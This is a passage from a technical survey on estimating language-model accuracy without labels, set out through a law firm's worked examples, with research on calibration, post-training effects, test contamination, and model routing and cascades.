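A second invented example shows how a method can explain nearly all the variation in a table of scores and still fail on a new benchmark. Suppose the benchmarks' average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the models' general levels have one of 10, and the remainder has one of 6. If these parts are independent, their variances are 400, 100 and 36. A method that uses both the benchmark's average and the model's level explains 500/536, or 93%, of the variation, and its average error is about 5 points. For a benchmark with no scores yet, the method can use only the model's level. The standard deviation of the unexplained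 part is then √436, or about 21 points, and the average error rises to about 17.

Hiding cells at random also leaves near-copies of the hidden scores visible. If a table includes two years of the same mathematics contest, a model's score on one closely predicts its score on the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged many duplicate versions for this reason, but their table still contains several years of the AIME contest and both the full and text-only versions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions. A firm that hides random questions from its old matters has the same problem if several of the questions come from one dispute.

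So the firm mainly lacks a measure of how hard its questions are. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) notes that score tables discard all information about individual questions. The firm may be able to estimate difficulty from the questions themselves, even without labels.

### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and the amount of material to get through. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of five people.

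They then tested 15 models on these questions and rated each model's ability on the same scales. A model's ability in logical reasoning, for example, is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, they took the questions at each level of logical reasoning whose ratings on the other scales were no higher, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level.

The version published in *Nature* in 2026 gives an example with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Its abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on the same scales, and the model answered 90.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly. The hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model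 scored 13.3%. The demand ratings come from the questions alone, so they can show that OlymMATH is harder without other models' results, which a method based on a score table would need.

For numerical predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested it in three ways, and the results show how much random hiding flatters a method:

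| Hidden from training | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 1 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 |

A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the ratings on randomly held-out questions, with an AUROC of 0.84. Its AUROC fell to 0.79 when whole tasks were held out, and it dropped much further than the ratings did when whole benchmarks were held out. The fine-tuned model had probably learned features of particular benchmarks that did not apply to others.

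The small calibration error of 4 points may understate the error on the firm's single target task. The study gives one figure per model, and if that figure pools all the benchmarks, an overestimate on one could cancel an underestimate on another. Hiding whole benchmarks also lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, the kind the firm is likely to use, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models, and partly to combinations of demands that the training questions did not cover.

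To use this method, the firm would have a model rate its 1,000 questions, then average the predicted chances of success. It would not need to run its own model on them if that model had already answered other rated questions. However, the ratings do not account for the grading rule. Allowing partial credit roughly doubled the best score in *Legal Research Bench*, but it would not change the ratings.

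A benchmark's name is a poor substitute for such ratings. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions turned out to differ mainly in how much text the model has to search through. An old benchmark with "legal" in its title may likewise test something quite different from what the firm's questions test.

### Finer abilities without difficulty

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model labeled each question with the abilities it needs, and experts checked a sample of the labels. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 41 models from their answers on one benchmark and predicted their answers on another. The abstract reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 for these predictions, while the results section reports 0.77 to 0.81.

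The comparison with other methods is less impressive than it looks, because two of the baselines predict the same chance of success for a model on every question, which guarantees an AUROC of 0.5.

The method also has a limitation that AUROC doesn't measure. For each ability, the formula subtracts the question's difficulty from the model's ability. The difficulty of a new question is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.5 for every new question. If a model's algebra ability is 0.8, the difference is 0.3 for every new algebra question, whether it comes from a school test or an olympiad. Two questions that need the same abilities therefore get the same prediction. The method may still rank questions well within a benchmark, because some abilities are harder than others. But if a new benchmark has harder questions of the same types, its predicted accuracy won't fall.

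### Giving old questions new weights

The firm could instead use its old labeled questions directly, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. This is called importance weighting. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the probabilities of drawing question x from the old and new collections. The weight of an old question is

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x),

and the estimated accuracy is

Â = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

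where zᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as before.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 old questions were about contracts, of which the model got 90% right, and 200 were about litigation, of which it got 50% right. Its old accuracy was 82%. If 30% of the new questions are about contracts and 70% about litigation, each old contract question gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each litigation question gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimate is

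(0.375 × 720 + 3.5 × 100)/1,000 = 62%.

The method requires overlap: p_old(x) must be above zero wherever p_new(x) is. If a tenth of the new questions are about tax and none of the old ones were, reweighting the old questions can't show how accurate the model is on tax. The model must also be as accurate on new litigation questions as on old ones of the same kind, which nobody can check without labels.

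Large weights also make the estimate noisier. Here, the 1,000 old labels are only about as informative as 380 labels drawn at random from the new questions, because most of the estimate depends on 200 litigation questions. Capping the weights makes the estimate less noisy but biases it. With a cap of 2, the estimate would be 67%, closer to the old accuracy.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to programming tasks in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*. Programming prompts have no obvious categories like contracts and litigation, so the researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then trained two neural networks to estimate how likely each prompt was under the old and new collections. They capped the weights at the 90th percentile. The two collections were BigCodeBench and a set of 992 problems from HumanEval and variants of it. The researchers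 used each collection to predict the scores of four CodeLlama models on the other.

The average error was 1.1 points on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution, not whether it works. They predicted the share of working programs for only one model, with errors of 2.2 and 2.1 points.

Their results also suggest that there was little shift to correct. A linear regression had an average error of 1.7 points, and its errors in one direction were the exact opposites of its errors in the other. For the largest model, the errors were 0.9 and −0.9 points. We would expect this pattern if the regression simply returned the average score on the old collection. If so, assuming that nothing had changed would also have given an average error of 1.7 points, and the weights reduced that error by only 0.6 points.

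The improvement also depended on the setup. Errors were as high as 5 points with other caps on the weights, and reached 17 points with only 100 prompts in each collection. Both collections consist of similar Python problems. Shi and colleagues did not test very different tasks or other programming languages, where overlap would be harder to achieve.

### Forecasting from a description

A language model may have learned enough about tasks and other models to predict a score from a description. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 predict missing scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned something about the benchmarks, or because it had memorized published scores. A fair test of forecasting has to prevent the model from using memorized scores.

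*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* does this on a large scale with a dataset called EvalCast. It contains 2,290 scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers, each paired with a description of the task, the data, the prompt and the grading rule. The forecaster sees the description and the name of the model, but no questions. These are the mean absolute errors, in points:

| Forecast | Papers from 2023–2024 | Papers from 2025 |
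|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores in the test set | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Nearest neighbors of the description | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's error was about a third lower than the error from using the average. At a true accuracy of 70%, its forecasts were about as good as an estimate from six labels, which would cost the firm $6,000. A forecast costs almost nothing, so it is worth having, but it leaves a wide range of possible accuracies. Some of the improvement may come from accounting for how different measures behave, because the dataset mixes accuracy with other scores, such as word overlap between two summaries.

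The researchers took several precautions against leaked results. They removed dataset names and scores from the descriptions. In an audit of 60 descriptions, one failed the anonymity check and none revealed a score. The 2025 papers appeared after the forecaster's training data ended. When GPT-5 could search the literature, the researchers blocked the papers the scores came from. They had first tried its built-in web search, but it could identify about 70% of those papers.

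The strictest test used 79 new results from papers released in September 2025, with forecasts made before outside search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average score. On the main dataset, its errors were nearly the same for new benchmarks as for established ones. Both results make it unlikely that GPT-5 was mostly remembering scores.

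Despite these precautions, the descriptions may still leak information about the scores in one way. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote them from finished papers and listed what made each task hard or easy. The researchers gave it the score so that it could find the right experiment. Even if it never mentioned the score, it may have stressed the difficulties more when the score was low. The firm would have to describe its questions without knowing the result, so its description might be less informative.

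The forecasts were more useful for comparing tasks. In one example, GPT-4o solved 65% of the word puzzles that a radio show gives callers on air and 6% of the show's harder weekly challenges. The forecasts were 68% and 14%. The firm could use such forecasts to decide which practice area to label first, although they may not separate areas of similar difficulty. In the earlier test on MMLU subjects, which all have the same format, such forecasts were almost unrelated to accuracy.

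The largest errors are also relevant to legal work. About a third of the 100 worst forecasts underestimated how errors build up over several steps. Suppose a strict grading rule requires an answer to meet nine criteria, and the answer has an independent 90% chance of meeting each. It would meet all nine only 39% of the time, so a forecaster that expects something closer to 90% would badly overestimate accuracy.

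### General ability and unusual tasks

Past scores can predict new ones because models that are good at one task are usually good at others. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, 131 of the 133 benchmarks had a positive correlation with a single measure of general ability. They also cite a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor accounted for 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Tasks that are hard for one model also tend to be hard for others, which is why a model's accuracy on MMLU subjects had a correlation of 0.83 with other models' average accuracy.

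Some of the evidence for such a simple structure is weaker than it appears. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in parts of their table with no missing scores, but one of those parts had only six models. Once each benchmark's average is subtracted, the scores of six models can vary in at most five independent ways, so the best two factors must explain at least 40% of the variation even if the scores are random.

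The correlations also don't show what would happen if a developer improved only one skill. Scores probably rise together largely because developers add computing power, data and training for many tasks at once. Suppose the developer of model C in the small table trained it further on mathematics alone, and its mathematics score rose from 70% to 90%. A regression on mathematics would then predict a law score of 35%, although C's ability in law hadn't changed. A mathematics score inflated by contamination would distort the prediction in the same way.

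General ability is a good predictor of scores on a new science exam, which resembles many tasks that developers already train and test for. It may be a worse predictor of accuracy on the firm's legal research. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the five benchmarks with the weakest links to general ability include tests of extracting the contents of documents, keeping answers faithful to a supplied text, and finding details in long conversations. Legal research involves all three skills. The firm could check how far public scores apply to its work by grading a few models on the same old matters. If the model with the best public scores does worse on those matters than a cheaper model, the firm should not use public scores to predict accuracy on its new questions.

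## Before-and-after studies: post-training, reasoning and contamination

Comparing different models rarely shows why their signals differ, because the models also differ in size, training text and fine-tuning. A cleaner design is to measure one model before and after a single change. If the change moves accuracy and a signal by different amounts, an estimator fitted before the change will be wrong after it. Most of these studies use open models, because researchers need a copy from before the change.

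### From base model to chat model

A base model has had only the initial next-token training. The best-known comparison of a base model with its post-trained version is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's two plots, which compare GPT-4's probabilities for options A to D with how often it was right. The base model was well calibrated, but it became much less so after reinforcement learning. In this training, the model generates responses and the highly rated ones are made more probable.

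In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Next-token training penalizes a model for giving the actual text a low probability. If a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but only 60% are right, lowering those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training should close the gap. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. They assume that training finds these improvements, and they have partial support for this assumption.

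They tested this in more than 650 experiments, sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one comparison of Mistral-7B versions, instruction tuning, which still uses next-token training, left the model fairly well calibrated. Further training on which of two responses is preferable made its calibration significantly worse.

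Training on rewards can make agreement between samples overstate accuracy, because it favors giving one answer every time. Suppose a calibrated base model gives the three possible answers to each question probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A sampled answer is right with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46%, and two samples also agree 46% of the time. If training rewards only correct answers, the model does best by always giving the first answer, which is right 60% of the time. Accuracy would rise from 46% to 60% but agreement would rise to 100%, so an accuracy estimate based on agreement would go from exactly right to 40 points too high. Human feedback can have the same effect if raters consistently prefer one answer, right or wrong.

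Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more consistent without making them correct. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of a response's first token fell steadily during training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models sampled fewer different answers after training, even to questions they had never solved.

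Newer measurements differ on how much reinforcement learning damages calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 after training on mathematics, and its overconfidence increased. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), most confidences were close to 1 before reinforcement learning and stayed there afterward. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct decisions reduced the calibration error to about 7 points on commonsense questions and 4 on content moderation.

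Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found almost no change. They derived confidence from how much eight sampled answers differed in meaning, and averaged the calibration error over four sets of factual questions:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.3 points | 18.6 points |
| Qwen | 25.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Mistral | 20.1 points | 20.6 points |

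Differences between the starting models may explain part of the disagreement, because a model that earlier post-training has already made overconfident has less calibration to lose.

More consistent answers can also be a sign of real improvement. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that training raised consistency by up to 27.6 points, and that these gains were correlated with gains in accuracy, with a correlation above 0.86. Some of the increase came from more responses reaching a readable answer before the length limit. As with the other signals, though, the estimated accuracy can be wrong even when the correlation is high.

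### Which stage removes the variety

Answers sometimes become more alike at a stage other than reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from every stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows how much this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

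| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate reasoning from two other models. The chat model, whose examples came from more sources, lost less at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the training data as well as the method.

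A model becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, so less variety doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. On one set of Python problems, 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

Post-training may also make the wording of the prompt matter more. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases than the base version. If the law firm repeats only one wording, it will miss that variation.

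### Reasoning before the answer

A model's reasoning may settle its answer before it states one. The answer's token probability is then less informative, because it measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right. Suppose a model asked for a limitation period reasons its way to "six years" in 60% of its attempts and to "four years" in the other 40%. Once it has written "the statute therefore allows six years", the probability that its final answer begins with "six" may be 0.99. When it has reasoned its way to four years, "four" may also get 0.99. The firm would see a confidence of 0.99 in either case, even though the model's answer varies between attempts.

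*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model that answers questions about images. When the model reasoned and answered again with its earlier answer in view, the answer's probability rose almost to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found a resulting calibration error of 36 points in the answer probabilities of a Qwen model trained to reason about questions that require combining several paragraphs. The AUROC was 0.72, so the probabilities still helped to rank correct answers above wrong ones, but in a similar model trained on mathematics the AUROC was only 0.52.

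In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by comparing Qwen3's answers with and without it. He sampled eight answers per problem in each mode from models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% on competition mathematics and from 65% to 77% on graduate-level science. The result held when he included only problems that both modes often got wrong.

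Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects can nearly cancel in an accuracy estimate. As shown earlier, consistency overestimates accuracy by the share of questions on which the model repeats a wrong answer every time. If the model did this on 30% of those difficult problems without reasoning and 60% with it, the overestimate would fall from 11 percentage points to 8.

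Turning reasoning on can reverse how a signal relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability raised predicted correctness with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. For the larger model, it lowered predicted correctness in both modes.

The Olmo experiments seem to show the opposite. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning models from reasoning, accuracy fell but the answers became no more varied in meaning. However, unlike Qwen3, which has a non-reasoning mode, those models had not learned to answer without reasoning. The measure of variety may also miss differences that determine correctness, since two similar-looking solutions can end in different numbers. Logical disagreement, which was measured separately, did rise on mathematics.

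In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident, so reasoning doesn't always cause overconfidence. On grade-school problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. For such models, subtracting a correction for overconfidence would make the firm's estimate worse.

### Rewards for guessing and for honest confidence

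Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring encourages models to guess. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing therefore has an expected score of 0.3. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.9, the deduction is nine points, and the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.

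If developers adopted this proposal, the firm would have to start counting replies of "I don't know" as wrong before comparing the rest for consistency. Otherwise, ten such replies would count as perfectly consistent even though none answers the question.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

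With a logarithmic penalty, the model could gain by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 50%, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of zero, would score 0.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the multi-paragraph questions, then tested on those and six other datasets. Calibration errors are in points.

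| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Rewarded for calibration too | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error on the trained task, but apparently only because accuracy rose. Accuracy and calibration error add up to 100 on that task and on the other datasets, which suggests that the model stated about 100% confidence in nearly every answer. The new reward worked much better, but less so on unfamiliar questions. If the firm's estimate were off by the full 21 points, it would be about as accurate as an estimate made from four labeled examples.

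Other attempts to train calibrated confidence have had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tried a similar reward on a larger Qwen model with little tuning of the settings. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that such training can fall short because models usually try only a few confidence values, so they have little chance to discover better ones. In its experiments, rewards for calibration reduced the calibration error but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Supervised training on confidence beforehand improved both calibration and this separation.

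Yu and colleagues trained the consistency of a model's answers instead of its stated confidence. Their reward favors correct answers that match the model's other samples and wrong answers that don't. Average calibration error fell to 11 to 13 points for all three models, and accuracy changed little on most of the datasets. A firm that fine-tunes an open model could use this method to make repeated sampling more informative, but it would need labeled questions for training.

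*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports a more favorable result for reasoning. It compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, including Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, and found that the reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately. The prompts told the models to reason about their confidence before stating it, which may have helped. Damani and colleagues found that adding such reasoning to the model trained only for correctness reduced its calibration error from 46 to 39 points on the other datasets.

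A model's confidence also depends on how the firm asks for it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or their answers. A model can answer memorized questions correctly and confidently without being able to answer similar new ones. If some calibration tasks contain memorized questions, an estimator fitted to those tasks can overestimate the model's accuracy on new tasks.

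Suppose the firm calibrates on 1,000 public questions, of which the model has memorized 400:

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 400 | 0.99 | 100% |
| New to the model, high confidence | 300 | 0.95 | 80% |
| New to the model, low confidence | 300 | 0.60 | 40% |

The firm's own questions are all new to the model. Half get high confidence and half get low, with the same success rates as in the last two rows, so the true accuracy is 60%. The estimators give:

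| Method | Estimate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average past accuracy | 76% | +16 |
| Difference of confidences | 67% | +7 |
| Past success rates for high and low confidence | 66% | +6 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 60% | 0 |

High-confidence answers appear to have a 91% success rate on the public questions because 400 of those 700 answers were memorized. ATC avoids this problem here because it only requires the number of answers above the threshold to equal the number of correct ones, and memorized answers that are all correct and all above the threshold add equally to both counts. This no longer holds if memorization makes answers correct but not confident, or the reverse.

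In a controlled study of how contamination affects accuracy, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing small models on 25 billion more tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion of these tokens included five copies of the GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MBPP (Python problems) tests. Scores jumped at first, but the advantage had almost vanished by the end of the 25 billion tokens.

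The contaminated models' advantage returned after post-training on clean data, when they usually scored more than 2 points higher than the clean ones, and up to 4 points higher. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of the advantage seems to have been real skill. A check of the base model could therefore miss contamination that affects the version the firm uses. Kocyigit and Yildirim did not measure confidence, so their results don't show how large the errors in the invented example would be in practice.

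*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, reports that deliberately adding full test sets late in training substantially changed scores. Test questions can also leak into training data by accident, since some filters meant to select high-quality text increased the share of leaked questions.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, tried to measure inflated scores in existing models. Their system, ArxivRoll, builds new tests every six months from recent scientific papers. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones, or pick the sentence that comes next. Each test is used for one round of evaluation and then published. The inflation score adds up relative gaps of the form

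2(a − b)/(a + b),

where a is accuracy on public benchmarks and b is accuracy on the private tests. With 80% and 35%, for example, the gap is 0.78. The total ranged from 0.48 to 1.41 for 14 open models, and was highest for some of the Qwen and Phi models.

These scores don't measure the amount of contamination. Putting sentences in order is a different task from answering exam questions, so accuracy could differ even for a model that had seen neither test. The experiments also limited responses to 50 tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 1% to 3% on the ordering task, where guessing among four options would give 25%, probably because it ran out of tokens before answering. Qwen3-14B scored about 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 30%. Failures like these raise the inflation score even if a model has memorized nothing.

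### The cost of fresh calibration tasks

The firm can avoid most contamination by calibrating on private questions or on questions written after the model's training ended. Its old matters are good candidates, and they resemble the new questions more closely than public benchmarks do. However, some of the answers may be in the training data if a judgment was published.

If the firm has to start from nothing, ten calibration tasks with 100 labels each would cost $1 million, as much as labeling all 1,000 target questions. Fresh calibration tasks make sense only if the labels already exist or the firm can reuse them for many later estimates. ArxivRoll avoids this expense by generating questions automatically, but accuracy on sentence ordering is weak evidence of accuracy on legal research.

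A cheaper option is to fit the estimator on public benchmarks and test it on a few old matters that the model is unlikely to have seen. If it overestimates accuracy on those matters, the cause may be contamination or a difference in difficulty or format, but the firm should distrust the estimator in any case.

### Refitting after an update

A new version of a model can change its accuracy, its confidence and how the two are related. Switching reasoning on or off can do the same. The firm then has to repeat different work for each method:

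| What the firm uses | What it must redo |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, overconfidence correction or entropy classifier | Grade the new model's answers to the calibration tasks and fit again |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Measure the gap between agreement and accuracy again, with the new settings |
| Agreement between models | Recalculate every pair that includes the new model |
| A prompt chosen without labels | Compare the prompts again |
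| Predictions from past scores | Collect the new model's scores; ratings of what each question demands remain valid |

Old estimators may still be useful for sorting answers. Althoubi fitted combinations of signals on one family of models and applied them to another, and the AUROC stayed above 0.80 in five of six cases. But a combination fitted on Gemma models had a calibration error of 34 points on Olmo models, compared with 10 for one fitted on Olmo. The firm could keep using an old classifier for a while to decide which answers lawyers should review first, but not to predict how many are right.

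Refitting costs much less if the firm has kept the correct answers and grading criteria, not just verdicts on the old model's answers. The firm can't tell whether a new answer is right just from knowing that a different old answer was wrong. With the correct answers and criteria written down, grading might take half an hour per answer instead of two hours, so grading 200 answers would cost $50,000.

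The firm can check a smaller sample before paying for that. Suppose the old estimator predicts 80% accuracy for the updated model on the calibration tasks, and lawyers find that 31 of 50 randomly chosen answers are correct. The 18-point gap is 2.6 times the sample's standard error, so the firm should refit the estimator. If 38 were correct, the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the true accuracy could still be as low as about 64%.

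## Applied studies: routing, cascades and deployment decisions

A firm with access to several models can use label-free signals to decide which one answers each question. In routing, a program chooses a model before any model answers. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a more expensive model if that answer looks doubtful.

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and a large one costs 10. The small model keeps the 60% of questions on which it is most confident, and gets 90% of them right. The large model gets 75% of the other 40% right. The cascade's accuracy is

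0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.84.

The small model runs on every question and the large one on 40% of them, so the average cost per question is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, half the cost of sending every question to the large model.

To judge this result, the firm needs to compare it with random routing. Suppose the small model alone would be right on 74% of all questions and the large one on 87%. The firm could also spend 5 units per question by sending a random 44% straight to the large model and the rest to the small one. Its accuracy would then be about 80%, so using confidence to choose the questions adds about 4 points.

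The cascade only needs confidence scores that rank the questions correctly, so uniform overconfidence does no harm. Deciding whether to deploy the system also requires knowing how accurate it is.

The difference matters when the questions change. If the small model's accuracy on the questions it keeps falls to 70% but its confidence stays the same, the cascade's accuracy falls to 72%. The firm gets no warning, because the cost is still 5 and the large model still receives 40% of the questions. If confidence had fallen too, more questions would have gone to the large model and the bill would have risen. To detect the drop in accuracy, lawyers have to grade some of the answers that the small model kept. In a random sample of 50, they could expect about 35 correct answers instead of 45, a drop of about three standard errors.

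### Early cascades

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) combines commercial models whose fees can differ by a factor of 100. The system learns from examples to score an answer using the text of the prompt and the answer. It matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. The saving depends on how much more the best model costs than the others.

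Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, used the small model's token probabilities instead. They tested two models from Google's FLAN-T5 family and measured the quality of the cascade's answers as the smaller model passed more questions to the larger one. The table shows the percentage by which several scores increased the area under the resulting curve, compared with choosing which questions to pass on at random.

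| Task | Sum of log-probabilities | Average log-probability | Least likely token | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +15.5 |
| Questions in Swahili (TyDiQA) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | +5.2 |
| Sentence relations (MNLI) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +10.4 |
| French–English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +3.0 |

None of the three simple scores beat random choice on all four tasks. On the translation task, the sum tended to send long answers to the large model, while the average tended to send short ones. The same length biases affect accuracy estimates. The learned rule, which combines several percentiles of the token probabilities, was the most consistent. But training it requires labels for both models, because it learns to recognize questions that the large model gets right and the small one gets wrong.

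### Smoothie: routing without labels

Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, avoided labels by comparing the models' outputs. Their method converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the squared distance δ between each pair of outputs. If the models' errors are independent, model A's expected squared distance from the true answer is

½(δ_AB + δ_AC − δ_BC).

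With δ_AB = 5, δ_AC = 6 and δ_BC = 9, the distances from the truth are 1 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so the method chooses A. If B and C shared errors and δ_BC were only 3, the distances would be 4 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so A would come last. Ranking models by their agreement has the same weakness.

One version of Smoothie computes a single score per model for the whole task. It chose the best model in 9 of 14 tests on seven tasks. On a task of extracting definitions from legal texts, its choices scored 61.5% among smaller models and 70.9% among larger ones. Models chosen using 50 labels averaged 60.5% and 69.4%, so Smoothie would have saved the law firm $50,000 in labels on this task.

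Another version scores the models separately for each question, using their outputs on the most similar question. Guha and colleagues tested it on a mixture of the legal task, trivia and reading comprehension:

| Method | Accuracy, models of about 3B parameters | Accuracy, models of about 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| Router using 50 labels | 51.0% | 71.7% |
| Best single model | 52.3% | 73.2% |
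| Smoothie, one score per model | 51.3% | 66.5% |
| Smoothie, scores for each question | 58.7% | 75.0% |

The last version beat even the best single model, which the firm could not identify without labels. However, Guha and colleagues needed labels to find that using one similar question worked best among the six neighborhood sizes they compared.

Smoothie also doesn't save money on running the models, since every model has to answer every question. A variant avoids this by using stored outputs for 250 other questions. It was less accurate than the full method but better than choosing at random. Neither version estimates accuracy, because a distance between meanings doesn't correspond to any particular share of correct answers.

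*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) estimates whether a model's answer is correct from the probabilities a second model computes while reading it. This method was competitive with a trained router on reasoning tasks but much worse on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The two methods routed between different models, so the comparison is rough.

### How accurate the estimates must be

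Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that the best router within a budget chooses the model with the highest value of

q̂ − λĉ,

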